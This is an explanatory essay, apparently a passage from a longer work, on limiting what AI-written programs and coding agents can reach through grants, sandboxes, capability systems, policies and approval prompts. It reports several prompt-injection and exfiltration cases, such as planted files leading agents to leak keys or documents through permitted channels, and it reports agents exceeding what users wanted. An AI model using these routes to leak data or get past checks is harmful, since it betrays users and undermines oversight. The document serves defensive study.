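The sales program can still do harm with only its two grants, even if the manager's sandbox has no bugs and nothing leaks through timing. The grants limit which files the program can use, but not what it does with them.

Take a month with $105,000 of sales and $5,000 of refunds, which the records store as negative numbers. A correct program adds everything up and reports $100,000. A faulty version might differ in one line:

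```
total = total + amount         # 105,000 - 5,000 = 100,000
total = total + abs(amount)    # 105,000 + 5,000 = 110,000
```

The function `abs` drops the minus sign. Both versions read the same records, make the same calls to the host and write one number to the same file, so the host has no basis for stopping only one of them.

Other harms arise only when a program holds two grants at once, or when somebody outside the sandbox acts on what the program produced.

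### Grants that are dangerous together

A program that can read the sales records can send them to a stranger if the manager also gives it network access to fetch exchange rates. It could not do this with either permission alone.

*ChainCaps* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent preparing a summary for executives. The agent reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. The rules permit every step, but the whole sequence breaks the company's policy.

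Checking each tool in advance doesn't prevent harm that comes from using tools together. In a case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026), one tool reads a database and another updates projects on GitHub. Both pass the advance check because neither combines sensitive data with outside communication. ToolGuardian blocks the GitHub update only at run time, when it follows a database read, so the check needs a record of the agent's earlier actions.

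A user who permits each step may not want the combination. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes an agent that could read its own conversation history and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The user had approved both powers but had never agreed to send the history to a recipient named in planted text.

The number of possible tool combinations grows quickly. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in the AgentDojo benchmark by their effects. 44 only look up the user's own data, and 24 write something or act on the outside world. The last one fetches web pages, and it needs checking too because the address it requests can carry data out. There are therefore 44 × 25 = 1,100 ways to follow a look-up with a riskier action. Most are harmless, but a person who could review 69 tools would struggle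 to review 1,100 pairs.

One remedy is to track the data itself, as TACIT does with its wrapped secrets. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, mentions a simpler one: ensuring that no component has both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The manager could have a separate program fetch the exchange rates and save them to a file before the sales program starts. The fetching program would have network access but no sales records, and the sales program would have the records and the saved rates but no network access.

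### Output that others act on

The manager might order stock or pay bonuses based on the $110,000 figure. All the damage would then happen outside the computer, through people doing their jobs properly with bad information.

Software outside a sandbox can also act on the output of code inside it, and the sandbox does not restrict that software. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that files the agents were allowed to write inside their sandboxes could later cause trusted programs outside to run commands.

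The format of the output therefore affects the risk. A spreadsheet can contain formulas, which the manager's own software calculates when it opens the file. A plain-text report gives that software much less to act on, though a false report can still mislead people.

### How narrow should a grant be?

Applying least authority means deciding how much a grant covers, how long it lasts and exactly what it refers to. Four research systems from 2026 explore these choices. Each system's designers tested it themselves on tasks and attacks they chose, so the results are better evidence that the mechanisms work as intended than that they would withstand a determined outside attacker.

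In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) divide a repair job among four AI agents with different powers. One coordinates, one runs the tests, one edits the code and one checks the repair. If a single policy covered the whole job, all four could edit code, because the repair requires editing. That would include the agent that reads the test output, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Their system, CapScope, gives that agent no write access, so it can't carry out a planted request to change a file.

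CapScope sets an upper limit on the job's powers before any agent opens a file. A language model is given only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and it proposes the powers the job will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it as the limit. The coordinating agent can pass on powers within this limit but can never exceed it. CapScope's "capabilities" are entries in a table that the host checks whenever an agent names a file or command. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not an object-capability system.

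The test covered five small Python repairs, five kinds of place to plant instructions, and four sets of rules. Each combination ran three times, making 300 runs.

| Rules | Planted action carried out | Repair completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| One policy tailored to the job | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| Separate powers for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

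The fixed list barely helped, because the planted actions looked like ordinary work on the project. Dividing the powers among the agents prevented most of the remaining attacks without reducing the number of repairs (last two rows).

All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be wider than its subtask needs, or planted text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a subtask and therefore which powers it grants. They also state that CapScope does not prevent an agent from misusing a power it holds. For example, the agent that edits code could still make a harmful edit if planted text reached it. The tests used one model and small projects, so the rates may not carry over to larger jobs.

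Adam and colleagues go further and set a new policy before every tool call. They tried this on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, by replaying recorded sessions under different protections:

| Protection | Correct decisions out of six |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Sandbox with one fixed policy | 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 5 |
| Code analysis and a policy for each call | 6 |

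The fixed sandbox handled both versions of every scenario the same way, so it could be right only half the time. It blocked a file change the user wanted and allowed the agent to publish a private key. With a policy for each call, the prototype could hide the file containing the key and still publish the rest of the project.

Six decisions are a very small test, and Adam and colleagues also assumed an "oracle" that always supplied the right policy. Their result shows that a computer can enforce such precise rules once somebody knows what they should be, but working out the rules is harder than enforcing them.

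### How long should it last?

The sales program runs for a few seconds, and its grants end when it stops. A coding agent can work for hours and may need a particular file for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for a temporary power that an agent still has after the reason for it has gone.

Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, enforces a written contract for each task. The contract lists the agent's initial powers, the extra ones it may request, the events that end those grants, and the actions that are always forbidden. In one task, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test, and can request the second file when it reaches that step. PORTICO withdraws access to the second file once the tests pass. It runs the tests itself, so the agent can't extend or end a grant by claiming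 to have finished.

The main experiment compared PORTICO with a copy that gave out the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten later attempts to reread a file, while the copy allowed all ten. In six other cases the agent tried to use an expired grant to change something, and PORTICO stopped all six while the copy stopped none. The design almost guarantees these results by definition, so they confirm that the code works as designed but don't measure how often agents misuse old grants in practice.

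A wider test placed forbidden files and actions within the agent's reach in 17 scenarios. With full access, the agent broke the contract in every run. It did so in 82% of runs with a fixed list of permitted tools, 86% with an ordinary sandbox and none with PORTICO. However, the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation, so the result assumes that the contract was right.

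The tests give more evidence about how much narrow and temporary grants get in the way. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents that could never go beyond their initial powers completed 21% of the runs. When they could request more, they completed 161 of 185, compared with 180 of 185 under the fixed list. In a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, and a version that never withdrew grants completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended a grant too early or offered no way to renew it, and to agents that didn't ask for a new one.

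An agent can keep what it read from a file even after its grant ends, so an expiry date protects the file better against later changes than against leaks.

### A name or an object?

A grant can refer to a file by its name or to the file itself, and a name can later point to a different file. If the manager approves access to `rates.csv` and another program then points that name to the payroll file, a check on the name still passes. Several of Wasmtime's file-access flaws were of this general kind. An object capability avoids the problem because the program receives the open file and never has to look up a name.

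Most coding agents' tools accept only names, so Commey's system, ZTAC, puts a trusted program called a broker between the agent and everything else. The agent can't directly open a file, start a program or contact the network. When it sends a request, the broker works out which object the request would affect, applies the policy to that object, and checks that it has reached the same object before acting. If a person has to approve the request, the approval covers only that object, works once and expires after ten minutes.

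Commey tested ZTAC and two simpler protections on 74 scripted attacks, 46 ordinary operations and seven longer pieces of work:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for a person | Operations completed | Longer jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 | None | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| The same list, with commands in a sandbox | 56 | None | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
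| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The attacks included imitations of ten incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The list of permitted tools stopped none of the ten, and adding a sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for a person to review.

Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC disguised a secret and sent it to an address that the policy allowed. The agent had permission to read the secret and to contact the address, so this was again the problem of combined grants. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for recognisable keys, but such a scan catches only secrets that are sent undisguised.

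The 14 attacks held for human approval are hard to score. None succeeded in the test because nobody approved them, but in real use a tired or misled reviewer might approve some. ZTAC makes that less likely by showing which file a request would actually affect, though it can't detect whether a proposed change to the code is harmful.

Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them from confusing names with objects. One let an agent get approval to read a harmless test certificate and then use that approval on a file of secrets. Commey fixed all eight, but reports that testing more attacks kept revealing new ways for one object to have several names. Since Commey made this mistake seven times in a system designed to prevent it, other systems probably contain it too.

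ZTAC also requires approval for changes to files that other tools are known to run later. Somebody has to keep the list of these files up to date, and it can't cover everything. An agent that writes software has to edit code and tests, which will run when the developer next builds the project. Commey concludes that the only way to judge those edits is to review them.

### Who writes the policy?

All four systems depend on a policy that somebody has to get right. This is a serious objection to containment, because containment may only move the problem from understanding the code to understanding the rules.

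Ordinary users don't seem to find it easy to set rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on an AI model to review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

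The group with rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged each action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Yan's participants had little at stake in a simulated day, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own money.

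Specialists write most of the policies that computers enforce strictly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed research proposals and commercial agents and found that developers and administrators write the most reliable policies, in technical languages. End users mostly write plain-English instructions and rely on the model to obey them, so planted text can override those instructions.

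AI could translate those instructions into strict rules, but it makes mistakes that are easy to miss. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave a Claude model 372 plain-English access rules to turn into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results passed every test. Their own system, which breaks each rule into parts and checks the result at several stages, raised this to 50.3%. Much of the difference arose because the single prompt produced no usable code for 295 of the rules. On the 77 rules that both methods attempted, 74.0% passed with the single prompt and 90.9% with their system.

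The remaining errors often made access too broad. With the simple prompt, the model dropped the ownership condition from three of the five rules, among those 77, that restricted people to records they owned. Only three of the eight rules meant to forbid something did so. These samples are tiny. All 77 policies were valid code, so a syntax check would have caught none of these errors. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a policy does what its author intended either, because a model that gets a rule wrong may make the same mistake in the test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy therefore plan to separate writing policies from writing tests.

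Formal checks can help. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts the policy, and a solver (a program that searches for logical contradictions) looks for gaps and conflicts. The policy goes into use only when the solver finds none. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) also combines AI drafting with formal verification. But a solver checks a policy against requirements that somebody has stated. If nobody has said that the payroll is off limits, a policy that exposes it can pass.

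The best reply to the objection is that a short list of grants is much easier to check than the code. The manager's list has two lines, and anyone in the office can see that the payroll isn't on it. The list can also stay the same while an AI system rewrites the program every month. The dangerous mistake is granting too much, and a person can often spot that in a list this short.

This reply is convincing for the sales report and other jobs that need a few fixed files, but less so as the list grows. ZTAC starts with 26 rules about file names before anyone adds rules for a particular project, and a PORTICO contract must also specify when each grant begins and ends. Each line may be easy to read, but the reader also has to consider how the lines combine and what other programs will do with the output. At that point the policy resembles a program and needs its own tests. Santos-Grueiro didn't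 measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would write the same one.

If a model proposes the policy's grants before it reads any outside text, as in CapScope, planted instructions have little chance to influence them. The model could still propose too much access, by mistake or deliberately, so a person should read the list of grants when the data is valuable.

### Checking the result before it takes effect

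Even a perfect policy can't require the sales report to be true. The manager has to check that another way, and can do so without reading the program.

The obvious first test is to run the program on a folder of invented records with one refund and a known total, which would expose the `abs` mistake. Tests are less reliable against a hostile program, which might report the correct total for a small, tidy folder and a false one for the real records. Real records from an earlier month, with a total confirmed by an accountant, make a better test, but a program that passes could still misreport next month's total.

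The manager can also check each result. Comparing the reported revenue with the company's bank deposits would reveal a large discrepancy, whatever caused it. This works well when an answer is easier to check than to produce. The host could automate part of this check by accepting only totals between, say, $50,000 and $150,000. That would stop a figure ten times too high but not an incorrect total of $110,000. A second program that calculates the total independently would probably catch more errors, unless the same model wrote both programs and misunderstood refunds both times.

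Software is harder to verify than a revenue figure because there is usually no single number to compare. When an agent's output is more code, we again have to choose between reviewing, testing and containing it.

Staging holds changes back until these checks are done. Adam and colleagues' prototype keeps any file changes made by shell commands temporary until it has checked them against the policy. They propose extending this to everything an agent does for one request, so that either all the changes take effect or none do. Otherwise, an agent that breaks a rule at the fifth step leaves the changes from the first four in place. YoloFS, a file system that Commey discusses, lets a person inspect an agent's changes and undo them.

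For the sales report, staging can simply mean saving the file in a folder the office mail system doesn't read, then moving it after somebody has checked the total. Emails and payments should come after that check, because the manager can't reliably take them back. Keeping earlier reports makes an overwritten file easy to restore, but only if somebody notices that it has changed. People would probably notice a missing sales folder within a day, but a revenue figure 10% too high could stay in the accounts for a year.

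## What does containment cost in speed, effort and usefulness?

The manager spends a few minutes a month saving the sales report in a separate folder and checking its total. Programs run more slowly in the sandbox, and some don't run at all. Engineers have to build and maintain the sandbox, and it may show users so many prompts that they stop reading them.

### Running speed and start-up time

A program that mostly calculates loses little speed in Wasm. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) reports that a set of numerical programs called PolyBench took 1.16 milliseconds as native code on Linux and 1.44 milliseconds in WebAssembly Micro Runtime, or 23.6% longer. At that rate, a sales program that took four seconds as native code would keep the manager waiting about one second more.

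The slowdown is far larger if the runtime interprets the module instruction by instruction instead of compiling it first. In *Lumos*, Marcelino, Krennmair and colleagues (2025) ran eight small Rust programs on four Raspberry Pi computers, both in containers and in the WasmEdge runtime. Once running, compiled Wasm took at most 1.1 times as long as the containers. Interpreted Wasm took up to 30 times as long on programs that mostly calculate and up to 55 times on those that handle a lot of data.

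Containment slows moving data more than it slows calculation, because a guest has to go through the host's functions to move data. Even compiled Wasm took up to twice as long as the containers to fetch data and convert it between formats. *Roadrunner* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its Wasm functions ran faster than Docker containers when they needed nothing from the host, but more slowly when they used files through WASI.

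Start-up time matters most for programs that run briefly, as many AI-written scripts do. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels*, Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025) compared Wasmtime with Firecracker, the small virtual machine behind Amazon's Lambda service. They started each of three Rust programs 1,000 times on an AMD Ryzen 7 5700U processor. The table gives average times in milliseconds. A "prepared" virtual machine already had its network connection and other parts set up.

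| Program | Start: Wasmtime | Start: prepared virtual machine | Start: virtual machine from scratch | Run: Wasmtime | Run: virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the input | 5.6 | 30.1 | 94.1 | – | – |
| Draw a fractal | 16.9 | 30.3 | 94.2 | 161.8 | 151.1 |
| Filter an image | 188.0 | 31.1 | 96.3 | 149.1 | 101.2 |

Starting and running the fractal program took 179 milliseconds in Wasmtime and 245 in a virtual machine built from scratch. The image program took 337 milliseconds in Wasmtime and 198 in the virtual machine. Wasmtime's start-up time includes compiling the module, and the image program uses a large library, whereas the virtual machine's files already contained compiled code. Wasmtime can save its compiled code too, so the manager would wait for compilation only once for a program that runs every month. Saving the code doesn't help with a script that runs only once.

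Wasm loses much of its start-up speed advantage when it runs under software designed for containers. On the Raspberry Pi cluster, compiled Wasm started at most 16% faster than containers. Wiegratz found in 2023 that Wasm lost the most time during start-up in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

Stronger isolation for containers can greatly slow some workloads. gVisor, for example, intercepts a container's requests before they reach the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* estimates that it barely slows pure calculation, makes simple requests about twice as slow, and makes programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. Building software often involves opening thousands of small files, so gVisor could slow a coding agent badly. Compiler defences against Spectre can more than triple a program's running time, and would add to any of these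 slowdowns.

### Software that doesn't run

WASI's standard imports for command-line programs include no way to start another program, so a guest can't open a shell or launch a separate compiler. Support for threads, which let a program do several things at once, varies between runtimes. Many of Python's scientific packages contain machine code, so someone has to build a Wasm version of each before a guest can use it.

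Monty, a Python interpreter that the company Pydantic built for AI-written code, has even tighter limits in exchange for speed. According to the podcast Talk Python, it starts in about 6 microseconds, compared with nearly 3 seconds for Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to Wasm. The podcast gives over a second for container sandboxes, which seems high, since Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* gives hundreds of milliseconds.

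Monty starts quickly because it leaves out the standard Python interpreter and all C libraries, and supports only part of the standard library. Like a Wasm guest, a program in Monty can reach only what the host supplies. When the program calls a host function, Monty pauses it until the host returns the result.

When Monty came out, it couldn't run programs that define classes, a basic way of organising Python code. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, argues that this matters little for Monty's purpose, because a model that gets an error message about classes can rewrite the code without them. That is convincing for a 20-line script that combines the results of a few tools, but not for a task that depends on a large existing package, which the model can't rewrite on the spot.

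Monty's speed also comes partly from running inside the host's process, where Spectre is hardest to prevent. Pydantic still labels the interpreter experimental. Willison also got Monty to run inside Wasm, which adds a second barrier but loses some of the simplicity.

### Building and maintaining the limits

Old code is hard to move into a capability system because it relies on ambient authority. Suppose a function four calls below the start of the program opens a settings file by name. Under object-capability rules, it must receive the open file as an argument instead, so a programmer has to change every function in the chain above it to pass the file down. These changes make the program's needs visible, as intended, but large old programs contain thousands of such calls.

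Sandboxes that run ordinary software avoid that rewriting, but they need engineering of their own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes building Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, inside a full virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran there, and if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out, so that only the code it executes runs in the virtual machine. It also moved out the local connectors that link the agent to other software, because they were hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed databases on the user's computer. Corporate customers also complained that the isolation containing Claude prevented their security software from monitoring it.

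The most consequential failure was in a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) that Anthropic had written itself. The proxy let Cowork contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Someone showed that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at that service. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as granting access to every function available there. The established components, such as the hypervisor, held up well. This is a good reason to build a sandbox from widely used parts, though the custom code that joins them is hard to avoid.

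Network grants also need regular attention. Anthropic recommends having a proxy add keys to the agent's requests, much as LeakLess does. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request, insert the key and encrypt it again. The sandboxed software has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs ignore proxy settings. Every new service the agent needs requires more configuration. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason.

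### Approval prompts

The simplest alternative to a sandbox is to ask a person before each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. But when Claude presents a whole plan, which gives users something substantial to judge, they reject it 39% of the time.

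Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic replacement. Even so, a safeguard is weak if it misses more than four in five obvious dangers.

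Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, it was 70%, compared with 43% among the rest. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

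A sandbox reduces how often an agent has to ask for permission, because the agent can act freely within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic says that adding one to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also uses sandboxes. Its *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company preferred a sandbox without network access to an extremely detailed list of permitted commands. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures measure different things and come from the companies that sell the products, but both suggest that sandboxes greatly reduce interruptions.

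Claude Code's auto mode also saves users' attention, by having a classifier approve or block each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

A classifier also has little evidence of an attack when the attacker's instructions come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing an inconspicuous request for cloud keys. Claude sent out the keys in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

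### Why coding agents are hard to confine

A plug-in that turns bytes into pixels needs no grants, and the sales program needs two that anyone can list before it starts. But a coding agent finds out what it needs as it works. It may read an error message, decide a package is missing, download it, run its installation script and start a test server. Each step needs a program, file or address that nobody could have named at the beginning.

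Installing packages is especially awkward because it combines network access, permission to write files, and code from strangers that runs immediately. The agent can't download packages if the sandbox blocks the network, but with network access it can send out whatever it has read. If the host fills a package store in advance, the agent can install from it without network access, but only packages that somebody expected it to need.

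Product designers compromise by setting a narrow default and allowing exceptions. The editor Zed stops its agent's terminal from writing outside the project or contacting the network, but the agent can ask for temporary extra rights and give a reason. It can't ask to change the project's Git folder, because it could plant commands there that later run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is partial in another way, since it covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the agent's own file tools and connectors run directly on the user's machine.

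### Why capability systems stayed niche

Researchers described capabilities in the 1960s, and several companies and universities built computers around them. Intel's iAPX 432, released in 1981, was the best-known commercial attempt. It ran much more slowly than Intel's ordinary processors and sold poorly. The old belief that nobody could revoke or confine capabilities also discouraged people from adopting them.

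Compatibility was probably the larger obstacle. By the time capability systems were fast enough, people had a lot of software written on the assumption that it could open any file its user could. Adapting that software took work, and the benefit was hard to sell because it was the absence of an attack. The parts of the idea that did spread, such as the way a Unix shell passes open files to commands, required little change to existing programs.

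Wasm has met similar resistance. Docker's founder, Solomon Hykes, wrote in 2019 that nobody would have needed to create Docker if Wasm and WASI had existed in 2008, according to Wiegratz. Six years later, Fiasco and colleagues still described containers as the basis of most platforms for running small cloud functions. Containers run ordinary Linux software unchanged, while Wasm requires a new build and sometimes new code.

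AI reduces some of this effort. Models can work with unfamiliar interfaces, and agents using TACIT did about as well in a rare form of Scala as with ordinary tools. Models can also write much of the tedious code that passes files down a chain of functions. But the weaker model tested with LACUNA had most of its code rejected in one set of tasks, so these benefits depend on the model. Someone also still has to decide what a program should be able to reach, and so far the most popular coding agents have relied on the shell. Capability systems therefore look much more practical for small new programs than they did ten years ago, but not yet for the large old systems that most companies depend on.

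### Do strict limits backfire?

Strict limits can leave people less safe if they respond by switching protection off, and there is evidence that they do. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some users write a standing rule that permits any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. In a Cursor forum thread titled *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, one user's sandbox kept disrupting routine Git commands, and a reply suggested going back to the older system of approved commands.

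Most of these figures, however, show people avoiding requests for approval rather than limits on what a program can reach. They support sandboxes as much as they count against them, because a good sandbox removes most of those requests. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the practitioners interviewed and surveyed were also more comfortable granting bounded, low-risk access. Salerno and colleagues add that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

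The objection is still strong for coding agents, where a limit that blocks one necessary step can ruin hours of work. PORTICO, for example, left some jobs unfinished when its contracts ended a grant too early. The objection is much weaker for narrow tasks like the sales report, because the manager has no reason to switch off a sandbox that adds a second to the job and never prompts for input.

The table gives a rough guide to how much containment different tasks can bear, judging from these costs.

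| Task | What it needs | Containment it can bear | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, such as an image filter | Data in, data out | Wasm component or object-capability language, with no grants | Writing to a narrow interface |
| Data transformation, such as the sales report | A few known files | Wasm with read-only input, no network, and output that the host saves | Slightly slower running |
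| Short script that combines an agent's tools | A few host functions | Monty or MicroPython, preferably inside Wasm | Missing Python features |
| Data analysis with scientific packages | Native libraries and large files | Container with gVisor, or a small virtual machine, with packages installed beforehand and no network | Start-up time, slower file access and choosing packages in advance |
| Coding agent on an existing project | Shell, packages, tests and some network access | Virtual machine with only the project folder, a short list of addresses and keys kept outside | Maintaining the proxy, and interruptions when a grant is missing |
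| Changing live systems | Power over the things it could damage | Narrow, short-lived credentials, with a person reviewing each important change | Human attention |
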